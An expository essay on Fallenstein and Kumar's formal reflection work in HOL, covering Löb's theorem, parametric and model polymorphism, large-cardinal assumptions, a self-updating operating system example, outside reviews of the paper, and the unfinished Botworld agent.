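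Suppose a system has a rule that infers φ from a proof of Pr ⌜φ⌝, where Pr is a provability predicate that obeys the usual laws of provability and also counts proofs that use the rule. The system can then prove Pr ⌜Pr ⌜φ⌝⌝ → Pr ⌜φ⌝ for every φ. This is an instance of reflection for the formula Pr ⌜φ⌝, so by Löb's theorem the system proves Pr ⌜φ⌝. The rule then gives φ, so the system proves every formula.

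Researchers working on Nuprl, a prover based on constructive type theory, found two ways around this. Knoblock and Constable (1986) proposed an infinite series of logics, with a rule linking formal provability at one level to the logic one level below. Harrison knew of no practical work that used the scheme. Allen, Constable, Howe and Aitken (1990) kept a single logic and attached a number to each use of the rule, requiring any use inside a proof being reasoned about to have a lower number. Their rule adds no theorems, although the logic cannot prove this about itself. Howe later modified the type theory so that each universe could describe the meaning of the lower ones, and then derived the rule instead of adding it.

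Nuprl thus gets reflection inside one logic without adding axioms that strengthen it. But a rule that adds no theorems cannot supply the implication the agent needs, that if φ is provable then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that implication only if it can also prove φ. The rule can save work when the system has already established that a statement is provable, but it gives the agent no grounds to approve a successor whose proofs are still unknown.

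Milawa, Jared Davis's prover for a first-order logic, can replace its own proof checker. The current checker must first verify a proof that the new one accepts only what the original logic can prove. This requirement has the form "if the new checker accepts φ, then φ is provable", and Löb's theorem does not rule it out because the conclusion of the requirement is only that φ is provable. A new checker can run much faster by taking larger steps. Checkers can be replaced any number of times, since each is held to the same original logic.

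Milawa's test shows only that what a new checker accepts is provable in the original logic. People who trust that logic take the remaining step from "provable" to "true" themselves. An agent that must prove its successor's actions good has to take that step inside its own theory, which, if consistent, cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

### An endless sequence of theories

In the finite tower, each theory trusts the one below it. Suppose instead that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on forever, so that the agent never runs out of levels. The simplest such sequence is inconsistent. All the theories have the same form, so T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

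The tiling research fixed this by making the trust conditional. Let the basic theory be Peano arithmetic, and let ψ(n) mean "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Each Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if ψ(n) holds. The agent can confirm ψ(n) by computation for any particular n, so it can always trust the next theory. But T₀ cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, which it would have to do to raise all the indices. The resulting theory is consistent, and no successor has to fall below Peano arithmetic.

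With this repair, T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. By the index argument, assuming in T₀ that ψ(n) holds for every n leads to a contradiction. T₀ therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which can happen only if ZF is inconsistent. Almost all mathematicians believe that ZF is consistent, and an agent should not have to believe otherwise to trust its successor.

Fallenstein and Soares report a better version, which Fallenstein had worked out in 2013. Every theory in the sequence proves only true statements, and each Tₙ has reflection for Tₙ₊₁. This reflection covers only statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a computation can decide ψ. "Up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" is of this kind if the environment is computable. An agent can then justify an indefinite series of rewrites.

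The restriction also avoids the procrastination paradox. If a statement of this form is false, some finite stretch of time refutes it. No finite stretch refutes "someone will press the button eventually", so the reflection principle does not apply to that goal. Comparisons of total reward fit the required form if later rewards are discounted and the rewards and discounts are rational and computable. The agent adds up rewards to some finite time and assumes its own plan earns the highest possible reward afterwards. It must show that the result is never below what the default earns in any finite time.

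### A number the theory does not know

*Parametric polymorphism* takes another approach, in which every generation uses the same theory. One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers credited the idea to Fallenstein. Start with a theory T that is true of the natural numbers, such as Peano arithmetic, and add a symbol κ (kappa) for a natural number whose value the theory does not fix. Call the result Tκ, and give it the following axiom for every formula φ:

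κ > 0 → (□Tκ ⌜φ⌝ → φ[κ − 1])

Here φ[κ − 1] is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. If φ does not mention κ, the axiom is ordinary reflection under the condition κ > 0. Taking φ to be a contradiction gives "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem as long as Tκ cannot prove κ > 0.

Tκ is consistent because the natural numbers satisfy it whatever value κ has:

- If κ is 0, the new axioms hold because their condition is false.
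- Suppose the axioms hold when κ is n. Then everything Tκ proves is true when κ is n. If Tκ proves φ, then φ is true for κ = n, and this is what φ[κ − 1] means when κ is n + 1. The axioms therefore hold when κ is n + 1.

The agent's goal has to mention κ as well. Suppose the agent must prove that its action keeps the world safe for the next κ steps, and its successor, acting one step later, must prove the same about its own action. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom lets the agent conclude from the successor's proof that the world is safe for κ − 1 steps from the successor's turn. The agent proves directly that the present step is safe, which brings the total to κ steps. The agent may therefore build the successor, which can build another in the same way with the same theory Tκ.

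Each replacement shortens the guarantee of safety by one step, but the step that has just passed makes up for the loss. From outside the theory, the designers can see that the reasoning is correct for every value of κ, so the world is safe for any finite number of steps. They need to assume only that T is true of the natural numbers.

The agent itself cannot draw that conclusion. Tκ does not rule out that κ is small and that some distant successor's proofs are worthless, although the agent's goal does not extend that far. The goal must also divide into separate time steps, which excludes a task with no deadline, such as pressing the button eventually. It is also unclear what κ measures, or what it would mean for an agent to believe Tκ. In Fallenstein and Kumar's version for HOL, by contrast, the corresponding number counts nested strongly inaccessible cardinals.

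## Model polymorphism: a reflection theorem usable at every replacement

Fallenstein and Kumar introduce the last part of their work with the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but must be able to replace itself with an updated version. How much reflection the system needs depends on how freely it may change.

The replacement mechanism has to refuse some updates, because the next version could otherwise overwrite the file. A simple rule accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that it leaves the file alone until someone invokes replacement again, and only if its own replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is absent or identical to the current one. The second condition can be checked by comparing the program text.

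Under this rule, uniform reflection from a single large type is enough for any number of updates. The designers verify once that the checker accepts only valid proofs. By reflection, every update that passes the check leaves the file alone until the next replacement. Since the mechanism never changes, the same argument applies by induction to every later update.

The drawback is that nobody can ever improve the mechanism, because even a faster proof checker would fail the comparison. Fallenstein and Kumar's more general rule drops the comparison and requires a proof that the updated version is safe, whatever replacement mechanism it contains. If the update also uses the general rule, its author must prove that every later version it accepts will be safe, which requires reflection inside the proof. The designers of the original system also need reflection to trust the author's proof. The basic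 reflection theorem cannot be used for both, because it assumes a large type that an inner proof is not allowed to assume.

An internal reviewer for Open Philanthropy found the example natural and knew of no other solution, but wanted the paper to survey alternatives. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* similarly proposes that when programs inspect and modify themselves, each modification must come with a proof, so that one can still prove properties of the whole system.

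### Making the number of large types a variable

With a second type variable ν, the inner reasoner could assume one inaccessible type while the outer reasoner assumed two. Each further level would need another type variable. This approach cannot give a single theorem for all levels, because no HOL formula can refer to n type variables where n is a variable.

Fallenstein and Kumar avoid the problem by placing all the large sizes inside one type. Their predicate LCA (for "large-cardinal assumption") takes a number and a collection of elements of µ:

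LCA 0 X ⇔ U(:ind) ≼ X

LCA (Suc n) X ⇔ strongly_inaccessible X ∧ (∃Q. LCA n Q ∧ Q ⊆ X ∧ Q ≺ X)

The symbol ≼ means "no larger than", so LCA 0 X means that some one-to-one function maps the individuals into X. Each further level requires X to be strongly inaccessible and to contain a smaller collection that satisfies the level below. The recursion can descend from µ to Q because HOL can quantify over collections, though not over types.

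LCA 1 U(:µ) means that µ is strongly inaccessible and contains a smaller collection that is at least as large as the set of individuals. This is equivalent to strongly_inaccessible U(:µ) ∧ U(:ind) ≺ U(:µ), the assumption of the basic reflection theorem.

LCA 2 U(:µ) unrolls to the following conditions:

- µ is strongly inaccessible;
- some Q inside µ is smaller than µ and is also strongly inaccessible;
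- some R inside Q is smaller than Q and has room for the individuals.

In symbols, U(:ind) ≼ R ≺ Q ≺ U(:µ), where Q and µ are both strongly inaccessible. In general, LCA t U(:µ) asserts that µ is the largest in a chain of t strongly inaccessible sizes, all larger than the type of individuals. The assumptions grow stronger with t, since dropping one of the lower members from a chain of t + 1 leaves a chain of t.

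### The theorem

For any particular number t, the new notation gives a reflection principle that allows t inaccessible sizes inside and requires t + 1 outside:

(thy, []) |- ⌜LCA t̄ U(:µ) ⇒ φ⌝ ⇒ LCA (Suc t) U(:µ) ⇒ φ

On its own, this is only a tidier version of the finite tower, in which each generation can assume less than the one before. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore strengthen the principle so that the inner proof must work for every t at once:

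∀v. (thy, []) |- ⌜∀t. LCA t U(:µ) ⇒ Safe t v̄⌝ ⇒ ∀t. LCA (Suc t) U(:µ) ⇒ Safe t v

If there is a formal proof that, for every t, LCA t implies that v is safe at t, then, for every t, LCA (t + 1) implies that v is safe at t. The inner reasoner does not know how many inaccessible sizes exist, so it has to give an argument that holds for any number of them. The outer reasoner needs one more inaccessible size than the inner reasoner assumed.

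Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, state the finite tower, which they call "descending trust", separately for each level. Model polymorphism replaces these statements with the single statement that Tκ₊₁ has uniform reflection for Tκ, where κ is a variable.

### A different model for each t

The quoted formula contains µ, and for such an input the basic automation produces the impossible assumption U(:µ) ≺ U(:µ). This problem does not arise here because the µ inside the quotation is only a name in a syntax tree. It need not denote a copy of the outer µ, and a valuation can assign it any non-empty set.

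In the central step, Fallenstein and Kumar's automation proves, for every t, that if LCA (Suc t) U(:µ) holds, then inner HOL has a model that makes ⌜LCA t U(:µ)⌝ true. The definition of LCA indicates where this model comes from.

1. The outer µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals. It can therefore serve as a universe of sets, in which the constants that define Safe have models that match their outer meanings.
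2. LCA (Suc t) also supplies a collection Q, smaller than µ, for which LCA t Q holds. Because Q is smaller than µ, its elements are exactly the members of some set q.
3. Let the inner type variable µ denote q, and let the inner variable t denote the image of the number t. The universe contains every subset of q and every function between such subsets, so the inner formula ⌜LCA t U(:µ)⌝ is true exactly when LCA t Q is, and LCA t Q holds.
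4. By the soundness theorem, the formula with the inner proof is true in this model. Since its condition LCA t is true there, ⌜Safe t v̄⌝ is true as well.
5. Inner and outer Safe have the same meaning, so Safe t v holds.

The collection Q depends on t. For t = 0 it only has to hold the individuals, but for t = 5 it needs five nested inaccessible sizes of its own. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, their proof constructs a potentially slightly different model for each t, which is roughly where the term *model polymorphism* comes from. A single inner proof has to work in many models, just as a polymorphic function works for arguments of many types. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, mentions that earlier writings on tiling agents used the name parametric polymorphism.

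The fifth step is the reason Safe may not contain type variables. If it contained µ, the inner version would be about q and the outer version about a larger type, so the inner one could be true and the outer one false. For example, suppose Safe t v included the claim that µ has at most t inaccessible sizes up to and including its own. If the outer µ had exactly t + 1 such sizes, q could satisfy the claim while µ would not.

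Most safety properties of programs lose nothing by this restriction. Programs, files and numbers of updates all have fixed types.

### What the first version can prove about itself

In the operating-system example, Safe t v means that the candidate version v and any updated versions it permits behave safely for t updates.

- Safe 0 v concerns v's own behaviour. It says that v leaves the file alone for as long as v is running, whatever happens after a replacement.
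- Safe (Suc t) v holds if Safe 0 v holds and every version that v would install satisfies Safe t.

Call the original system v₀. Its replacement mechanism installs an update v only after checking a proof of

⌜∀t. LCA t U(:µ) ⇒ Safe t v̄⌝

The designers want to prove the corresponding statement about v₀ itself, that LCA t U(:µ) implies Safe t v₀ for every t. They first verify Safe 0 v₀ by examining the code, as they would for a system that never replaced itself. They also verify that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs. The rest of the argument has two cases.

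*t is 0.* Safe 0 v₀ is already established. The assumption LCA 0 plays no part.

*t is n + 1.* Assume LCA (n + 1) U(:µ), and let v be any version that v₀ would install. Since the checker is correct, the required inner proof about v exists. The model-polymorphic theorem, applied at n, gives

LCA (n + 1) U(:µ) ⇒ Safe n v

We have the assumption, so Safe n v holds for every version v that v₀ would install. The behaviour of v₀ itself is also safe, so Safe (n + 1) v₀ holds.

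Together the cases give ∀t. LCA t U(:µ) ⇒ Safe t v₀. This is the statement that v₀ requires of its successors, with v₀ in place of v.

The proof is by cases, without induction on t. In the second case, the proof that came with v shows the designers that v is safe for n updates, so they do not need an earlier result about v₀.

The theorem is reusable because the two statements match. Suppose someone writes v₁, which has a faster proof checker but follows the same rule. They verify Safe 0 v₁, show that the new checker accepts only valid proofs, and repeat the argument by cases inside inner HOL. The result has the form that v₀ requires, so v₀ can install v₁. The same steps let v₁ install v₂. This requires thy to contain the definitions of LCA, Safe and the provability relation `|-`, and the inner reasoner must be able to derive the reflection theorem in thy.

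As Fallenstein and Kumar put it, the increase in the value passed to LCA cancels out the decrease in the argument of Safe. Each replacement uses up one inaccessible size and leaves one fewer update to cover.

### Two replacements, step by step

Assume LCA 2 U(:µ), with Q the inaccessible collection inside µ and R the collection inside Q that has room for the individuals. The designers' result about v₀ then gives Safe 2 v₀, which covers two replacements. Suppose v₀ installs v₁ with proof π₁, and v₁ installs v₂ with proof π₂.

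The designers do not know π₁ in advance. To apply the reflection theorem to it, they use the fact that µ is inaccessible. In the model that makes π₁ trustworthy, µ is the universe of sets and the inner type variable denotes the set that corresponds to Q. Since LCA 1 Q holds, π₁ applies at t = 1, and its conclusion is Safe 1 v₁.

Inside that model, π₁ has to deal with the same problem for π₂. One inaccessible size, Q, is still available there, and π₁ uses it as the universe of sets in which to interpret π₂. The type variable in π₂ now denotes the set that corresponds to R, where only LCA 0 is guaranteed. So π₂ applies at t = 0 and gives Safe 0 v₂. π₂ proves that case by examining the code of v₂, without reflection.

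| Proof | Inaccessible size used to trust it | Value of t at which it applies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the designers' own, about v₀ | none | 2 | Safe 2 v₀ |
| π₁, about v₁ | µ | 1 | Safe 1 v₁ |
| π₂, about v₂ | Q | 0 | Safe 0 v₂ |

The file is therefore safe under v₀, v₁ and v₂. LCA 2 gives no assurance about any further version that v₂ installs. For that, the designers would have to assume LCA 3, but they would not have to change any programs or proofs, because each proof already holds for every value of t.

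With model polymorphism, v₀, v₁ and v₂ all check proofs in the same theory against the same requirement, and v₂ is as capable of approving an update as v₀ was. In the finite tower, every rewrite leaves the system with a weaker theory. The number that falls from 2 to 0 appears only in the analysis of what the designers may conclude.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A system that requires its successors to satisfy exactly what its designers proved about it seems to trust itself, which Gödel's and Löb's theorems were supposed to rule out.

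When φ in the principle is the false proposition F, an inner proof of ⌜LCA t̄ U(:µ) ⇒ F⌝ for a particular t would mean that HOL with the added assumption of t nested inaccessible sizes is inconsistent. By the principle, no such proof exists if LCA (t + 1) holds. Assuming t + 1 sizes thus establishes that assuming t sizes is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem, no level establishes its own consistency.

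The quantifier over t does not close this gap either. If the designers assume that LCA t U(:µ) holds for every t, they can trust a proof that relies on any fixed finite number of nested sizes, but the theorem does not let them trust a proof that starts from that same assumption. To interpret such a proof, they would need a smaller collection inside µ that also has arbitrarily long chains, and their assumption does not provide one.

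Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form "if ψ is provable, then ψ". Let ψ be ∀t. LCA t U(:µ) ⇒ Safe t v. The model-polymorphic theorem starts from the provability of ψ, but its conclusion is weaker than ψ because it assumes LCA (t + 1) where ψ assumes only LCA t.

If HOL could prove the version that ends with ψ, then by Löb's theorem it would prove ψ itself for every v, including an update that overwrites the file as soon as it starts. But at t = 0, ψ means that this update is safe as long as µ has room for the individuals, which is false. The extra level in the conclusion prevents this. The self-trust argument still works with the extra level, because Safe (n + 1) v₀ only requires a successor v to satisfy Safe n v.

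### Trust in later versions only

The cancellation depends on a replacement between the proof and its use. *Vingean Reflection* describes two situations without such a replacement, in which an agent based on model polymorphism cannot use reasoning that it would have accepted from a successor.

In the imitation problem, an agent faces a difficult decision and sees an exact copy of itself that has already made the same decision. Both agents act only on proofs, so the copy must have proved its choice safe, and imitating it would save time. If the copy chose to install version v, the agent can infer that ⌜∀t. LCA t U(:µ) ⇒ Safe t v̄⌝ has a proof, and by reflection that LCA (t + 1) implies Safe t v for every t. But its own rule requires Safe t v to follow from LCA t, one level lower, so the agent has to find the proof again.

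In the similar notebook problem, an agent running out of memory writes a theorem in a notebook and reads it a week later. It can infer that it once proved the theorem, but reflection lets it recover the theorem only under an assumption one level stronger. If the theorem is a general mathematical fact that does not mention t, nothing compensates for the stronger assumption.

A commenter on the list objected that the agent should not be able to imitate a copy. Suppose a perfectly reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to take action *a*. The agent takes only provably safe actions, so it could infer that *a* is safe and then take it, whatever *a* is. The commenter wanted some version of the agent to have done the verification, and thought model polymorphism was on the right track for that reason. In response, the list's author stipulated that the copy must have reached its decision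 on its own, or at least that a chain of copies must end with one that did.

The same list credits model polymorphism with passing another test. An agent with a strict safety requirement may be unable to prove that it will be safe in future, and the requirement then favours shutting itself down. Some other proposals avoid this only by having the agent rewrite itself slightly at each step, whereas model polymorphism allows it to leave its code unchanged. Yudkowsky argued that model polymorphism passes the test in the letter but not in the spirit, since the agent can trust later versions only because they are later. The derivation in HOL partly supports him, because an agent relies on the falling argument of Safe whether or not its successor is modified.

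### Goals without a deadline

The reflection theorem holds for any predicate of t and v without type variables, but the argument by cases also needs a goal that divides into stages, so that a system is safe for n + 1 updates if it behaves well now and hands over to a successor that is safe for n updates.

The goal "someone will eventually press the button" does not divide this way and does not depend on t. Let E v mean that the button will eventually be pressed if v is in charge. If v₀ waits and leaves the task to a successor v, then E v₀ follows from E v, so reflection gives E v₀ under LCA 1 and every higher level. But the requirement also includes t = 0, where the only assumption is that µ has room for the individuals and the theorem does not help. There the designers would have to show from v₀'s own code that the button will be pressed, which is impossible if v₀ only waits. The case t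 = 0 therefore blocks the reasoning behind the procrastination paradox.

A system can still have a task with a deadline. If the goal is that the button has been pressed by the end of v₀'s turn, the case t = 0 is an ordinary statement about v₀'s code, and the system has to press the button itself. But the designers give up any goal that only an unlimited series of successors could fulfil.

### A second level inside the proof

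Fallenstein and Kumar state that the same reflection principle can be used within the proof that the replacement mechanism requires. The reasoning above supports them, since v₁'s author has to follow the same steps as v₀'s designers. They do not report carrying out such a proof, in which inner HOL would itself derive the reflection theorem about a further copy of HOL. The automation proves the outer theorem, for a given predicate and for all t and v.

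An external reviewer for Open Philanthropy called the work, as far as they knew, the first demonstration of a system that supports an arbitrarily deep tower of reflective reasoning within a general-purpose mechanised logic. This fairly describes what the theorem permits. The evidence that reflection works below the top level is the argument that the theorem has the right form, and the fact that inner HOL has the same rules as outer HOL.

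### How much to assume at the top

For any fixed finite number of replacements, LCA t U(:µ) with a suitable t is enough. To conclude that the file is safe after any number of replacements, the designers need LCA t U(:µ) for every t.

The assumption also has to be credible, because every proof in the series is conditional on it. If someone refuted LCA 1 in HOL, by showing that no type can be strongly inaccessible and larger than the individuals, then LCA t U(:µ) ⇒ Safe t v would be trivially provable for every t from 1 upwards. The replacement mechanism would then accept any update that was safe until its own replacement, and that update could go on to install anything. The designers' theorem would still be correct, but its assumption would be false from t = 1 onwards. Set theorists do not expect such a refutation, which would also refute the existence of strongly inaccessible cardinals in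 ZFC.

Fallenstein and Kumar observe that a model of HOL with the full assumption is easy to construct in ZFC plus the much stronger assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists. They add that set theorists often assume a Mahlo cardinal, and that researchers in dependent type theory have done so to justify inductive-recursive definitions, which introduce a type and a function on that type together.

They describe a Mahlo cardinal as a strongly inaccessible cardinal κ with exactly κ strongly inaccessible cardinals up to and including itself. Every Mahlo cardinal has this property, but the standard definition is stronger. It requires the inaccessible cardinals below κ to form a *stationary* set, which means that every closed and unbounded set of ordinals below κ contains at least one of them. Such a set is unbounded if it has members past every point below κ, and closed if it contains the limit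 of any sequence of its members whose limit is below κ.

The two notions are not equivalent. Let κ be Mahlo in the standard sense. The inaccessible cardinals below κ are unbounded, so their limits below κ form a closed unbounded set. Since the inaccessible cardinals below κ are also stationary, one of these limits, λ, is itself inaccessible. There are then λ inaccessible cardinals below λ, so λ fits Fallenstein and Kumar's description. Every Mahlo cardinal is therefore larger than some cardinal that fits the description, so the smallest cardinal that fits it is not Mahlo.

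The slip does not affect their result, because a cardinal of either kind is far larger than LCA requires. By definition, LCA t U(:µ) requires only t − 1 inaccessible sizes below µ when t is at least 1, so one inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals below it is enough for every t at once. Take ind to be countable, and let κ₁, κ₂, … be the first infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. Their limit is a union of countably many smaller sets, so it is not regular and therefore not inaccessible. Let µ have the size of the next inaccessible cardinal after that limit. For LCA 3, the chain consists of µ, κ₂ and κ₁, and for LCA 1,000 it consists of µ and the first 999 cardinals on the list.

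An argument made outside HOL does not need even the cardinal at the top. The model-polymorphic theorem holds for every type µ, and neither the inner proof nor Safe depends on the choice of µ. So in a set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals but none above them all, one can choose a separate µ for each t, large enough for t replacements, and conclude that the system is safe for every t. HOL cannot express this argument as a single theorem because it cannot state that a suitable type exists for each t.

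## What was built, what was not, and what followed

Fallenstein and Kumar wrote 1,800 lines of ML for the automation and about 1,000 lines of proof script, which establish general facts about interpretations that satisfy a list of constraints. The code is short because the description of inner HOL and its soundness proof already existed. It is public in the CakeML project's *hol-reflection* repository on GitHub.

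To build the code, a user downloads CakeML, sets a variable to its location and runs Holmake, HOL4's build tool. Holmake replays the proof scripts, so HOL4's kernel checks the theorems again on the user's machine. However, the instructions don't specify a version of CakeML, and CakeML follows the latest development version of HOL4. Old proof scripts often fail when the libraries they depend on change, so the code may no longer build. A new user may have to find matching old versions of both systems or repair the scripts.

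### An outside assessment

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, was deciding whether to fund MIRI and asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three recent MIRI papers. An external specialist in theorem proving reviewed the reflection paper, as did two internal reviewers who were mainly concerned with its relevance to AI.

Open Philanthropy's external reviewer knew of no earlier system of this kind. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, because it requires both knowledge of metamathematics and skill in building software. Universities could train a few more each year, but most of that teaching goes to more fashionable subjects. The implementation would take someone with the right background less than a year of full-time work, but the reviewer thought the time needed for the conceptual design was harder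 to predict.

The reviewer's first reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not used their reflection principle in a verification of any independent interest, and that the self-updating operating system was only a motivating example. The paper supports this. Its one worked predicate, Safe t v, means only that v is not the successor of t, and it lists a self-modifying system as future work. The second reservation was that the methods could fail at scale in unforeseeable ways. The reviewer recommended building the next project around a specific piece of software, with a benefit that expert developers who had never used a proof assistant could understand.

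The other reservation was that there did not seem to be an executable proof checker inside HOL. Inner HOL has a relation that defines which formulas have derivations, but a system that accepts updates needs a program that checks whether a given proof is valid.

### The kernel that already existed

Kumar and his colleagues had already built most of what such a program needs. In 2014 they wrote the functions of HOL Light's kernel as HOL functions, keeping close to the OCaml original. The OCaml code updates a stored list of definitions and can raise errors, which an ordinary HOL function cannot do, so their versions take the current state as an extra argument and return the new state along with either a result or an error.

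For each kernel function, they proved that a good state and good arguments lead to a good state and a good result. A theorem value counts as good only if it represents a sequent that inner HOL can derive. They then used Myreen and Owens's translator to turn the functions into CakeML code, with certificate theorems that extend the guarantee to it. An executable implementation of inner HOL's rules, proved to follow them, was thus available a year before the reflection paper.

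The reviewer was still right about the checker, because a kernel only supplies the individual steps. In a prover of this design, a proof is a run of a program that calls the kernel, and the run produces a theorem but no record of how the kernel reached it. An update must arrive with a written proof, and the receiving system needs a program that reads the proof, calls the kernel for each step, and compares the last theorem with the formula the system requires.

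Abrahamsson later wrote such a program, a proof checker first published in 2020 and described in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022). The checker is a HOL function that reads proofs in OpenTheory, a format that several HOL provers can write, and carries out every inference with the verified kernel. He proved that it accepts only proofs of true theorems, and the guarantee extends to the machine code that runs.

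Here "true" refers to the semantics of inner HOL, whereas the reflection theorem starts from provability. This difference does not matter, because the derivation of the reflection theorem uses the inner proof only to show that the formula is true in every model of its theory, and the checker's guarantee establishes this directly.

Two gaps remain between a checker of this kind and the reflection theorem. The first is that the theorem is about one fixed theory, thy, while the author of an update may want to define new constants during a proof. The checker could forbid this but doesn't have to, because every model of thy extends to a model of the larger theory. Any formula without the new names that is true in all models of the larger theory is therefore also true in all models of thy. Someone would still have to prove this for the checker's own records and connect it to the theorem that the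 automation produces.

The other gap is in how the update is named. The formula the update's author must prove contains the numeral v̄, where v is the code number of the new program. In the published example, quote writes the number 2 as Suc (Suc 0), so the numeral for v contains v copies of Suc. If a program's code number is its file read as one long binary number, a 100-byte program can have a code number of about 240 digits, and no computer could store its numeral in this form. A working system would need binary numerals, or a version of quote that acts directly on the syntax trees of programs. Neither needs a new idea, but either would require changes to the part of the automation that handles uniform reflection.

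### Slow progress on the sequel

In September 2016 Soares, who answered the reviews for MIRI, quoted both reservations and agreed with the overview. He added that Kumar was leading the follow-on project the reviewer had hoped for. It had been "slow going", he wrote, because rough edges in HOL had forced the project to work on HOL itself. Kumar was well placed to do this as a major contributor to HOL. MIRI also had an intern working on similar questions in a dependently typed language and was looking for a full-time researcher on reflection in type theory.

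Soares argued for continuing because writing an idea for reflection as code can reveal problems that the theory missed. He also wanted to encourage people who build theorem provers to support self-modifying systems, which he did not expect them to do by default. He did not intend anyone to build practical AI systems out of reflective theorem provers.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, funded the work under the 2015 grant that the repository acknowledges. MIRI announced that Kumar and Fallenstein would next develop toy models of agents that reason by model polymorphism inside HOL provers. The grant had the modest aim of implementing a model of one reflective principle to learn whether all the details worked out and how hard the job was. After that, Kumar and Fallenstein hoped to assess how far theorem-proving technology was from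 supporting reflective reasoning, and to improve it.

### An agent in Botworld

Kumar and Fallenstein chose MIRI's *Botworld* as the setting. It is a cellular automaton, a world of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules, and it contains robots. Standard models of AI put the agent outside its environment and connect the two by input and output channels. A Botworld robot is part of its environment. Other robots can inspect, reprogram or destroy it, and it can build new robots. MIRI had written Botworld in Haskell, and Kumar and Fallenstein formalised it in HOL so that they could prove theorems about it.

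The task was to build a Botworld agent that can change itself into a provably safe agent of the same overall design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot survives. The definition could also include a minimum utility that the agent may raise over time.

The agent follows the plan that Fallenstein and Soares described on paper. An untrusted suggester proposes a command with a proof, and a small trusted verifier uses a default command if the proof fails. The number of remaining steps in Botworld takes the place of the number of updates in the operating-system example.

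In January 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein described their progress at a conference in Asilomar, California. They had formalised Botworld, designed the suggester and verifier, and partly proved that the combination was correct. A library for model polymorphism was still in progress, as was a verified theorem prover called Candle, which the suggester was to use to write its proofs. They had released code as Botworld.HOL and put a draft report online.

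### Two obstacles

One difficulty was getting the agent to run its suggester, which is itself a program. Kumar and Fallenstein spliced the suggester's code into the agent's own code. They would have preferred a primitive called eval, which takes a program as data and runs it. But in a language with a verified compiler, eval also needs a formal meaning and a verified implementation, and in 2017 both were still research topics.

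The other difficulty was the running time of the reflection automation. The suggester's proof has to refer to Botworld, a utility function on Botworld games and the machinery of model polymorphism, so inner HOL must contain the definitions of all of these. The context that led to Safe had only six updates beyond the base. Kumar and Fallenstein found that doubling the number of definitions more than doubles the running time of the 2015 automation. They did not give the cause, but it may be that the program builds its model one update at a time and has to reason about a longer signature and interpretation at each step.

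As a partial remedy, they began a second reflection library that enters definitions as axioms wherever possible. With axioms for the basic properties of 0 and Suc, for example, the inner theory of numbers would not need step, start, isnum, abs or rep.

The 2015 program rejects axioms from users, because a false axiom can leave a theory without a model. The danger is much smaller if HOL4 has already proved the outer version of an axiom, since the certificate theorem then shows that the axiom is true in the reflective model, by the same argument the program uses for definitions. For an axiom with type variables, this argument covers only the finitely many instances that the program constrains. At all other types, a general theorem supplies a meaning for a definition but not for an axiom. This could explain why the new library axiomatised only some of the definitions, although Kumar and Fallenstein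 did not discuss the reason.

They also wrote automated tools for quotation between the levels of logic. A Botworld agent needs HOL4 at the top, Candle's logic inside it, and another copy inside that for the successor's proofs.

They concluded that a self-improving Botworld agent looked possible but would take more effort than they had expected. They estimated four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already put into the prerequisites. The external reviewer had put the whole 2015 implementation at less than one person-year. These are rough figures from different people, but they suggest that the reflection theorem was a small part of the work of building a system that uses it.

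### Kumar's account in 2019

The agent remained unfinished. By March 2019 Kumar was a safety researcher at DeepMind, and he looked back on the project in an interview that Creighton (2019) wrote up for the Future of Life Institute as *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. He said the goal had been to find out how far the theory was from working software and to understand model polymorphism better. The project was meant to end with a theorem about the Botworld agent, proved in a HOL prover.

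Proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had turned out to be a massive undertaking. According to Kumar, the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better sense of what the proof and a prototype agent would take. The theorem was therefore still unproved and the prototype unbuilt. The admission that the main theorem was missing is credible because the interview appeared on the funder's own website, where one might expect a favourable account.

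Kumar also mentioned logical induction, a method MIRI researchers published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. He thought it could give a satisfying form of self-referential reasoning. Two years earlier, he and Fallenstein had suggested extending the suggester–verifier design to reasoning of this kind.

### What has become available since

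Some of the missing parts now exist, because CakeML's developers needed them for other purposes. *Cakes That Bake Cakes*, by Sewell, Myreen, Kumar and colleagues, added dynamic computation to CakeML, so a CakeML program can now compile and run new code while it is running. The agent needed this to run a suggester without splicing.

Candle is also finished. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes it as a verified clone of HOL Light, with a proof down to the machine code that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. An agent that used Candle would have a proof checker already proved correct, whereas the designers of the operating system in Fallenstein and Kumar's example had to verify their checker themselves.

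Abrahamsson and Myreen also added a fast rule for computation to Candle's kernel and proved it sound. This could help an agent that proves things about specific programs, since such proofs often require working out what a program does on given inputs.

Candle does not replace the reflection automation. Its theorem concludes that an inner formula is valid, which is a fact about sets in µ. Proving the corresponding outer statement about robots or files still requires a reflective model and a certificate theorem. Candle's developers did not need that step, and they do not list the reflection paper among the earlier work that led to their prover.

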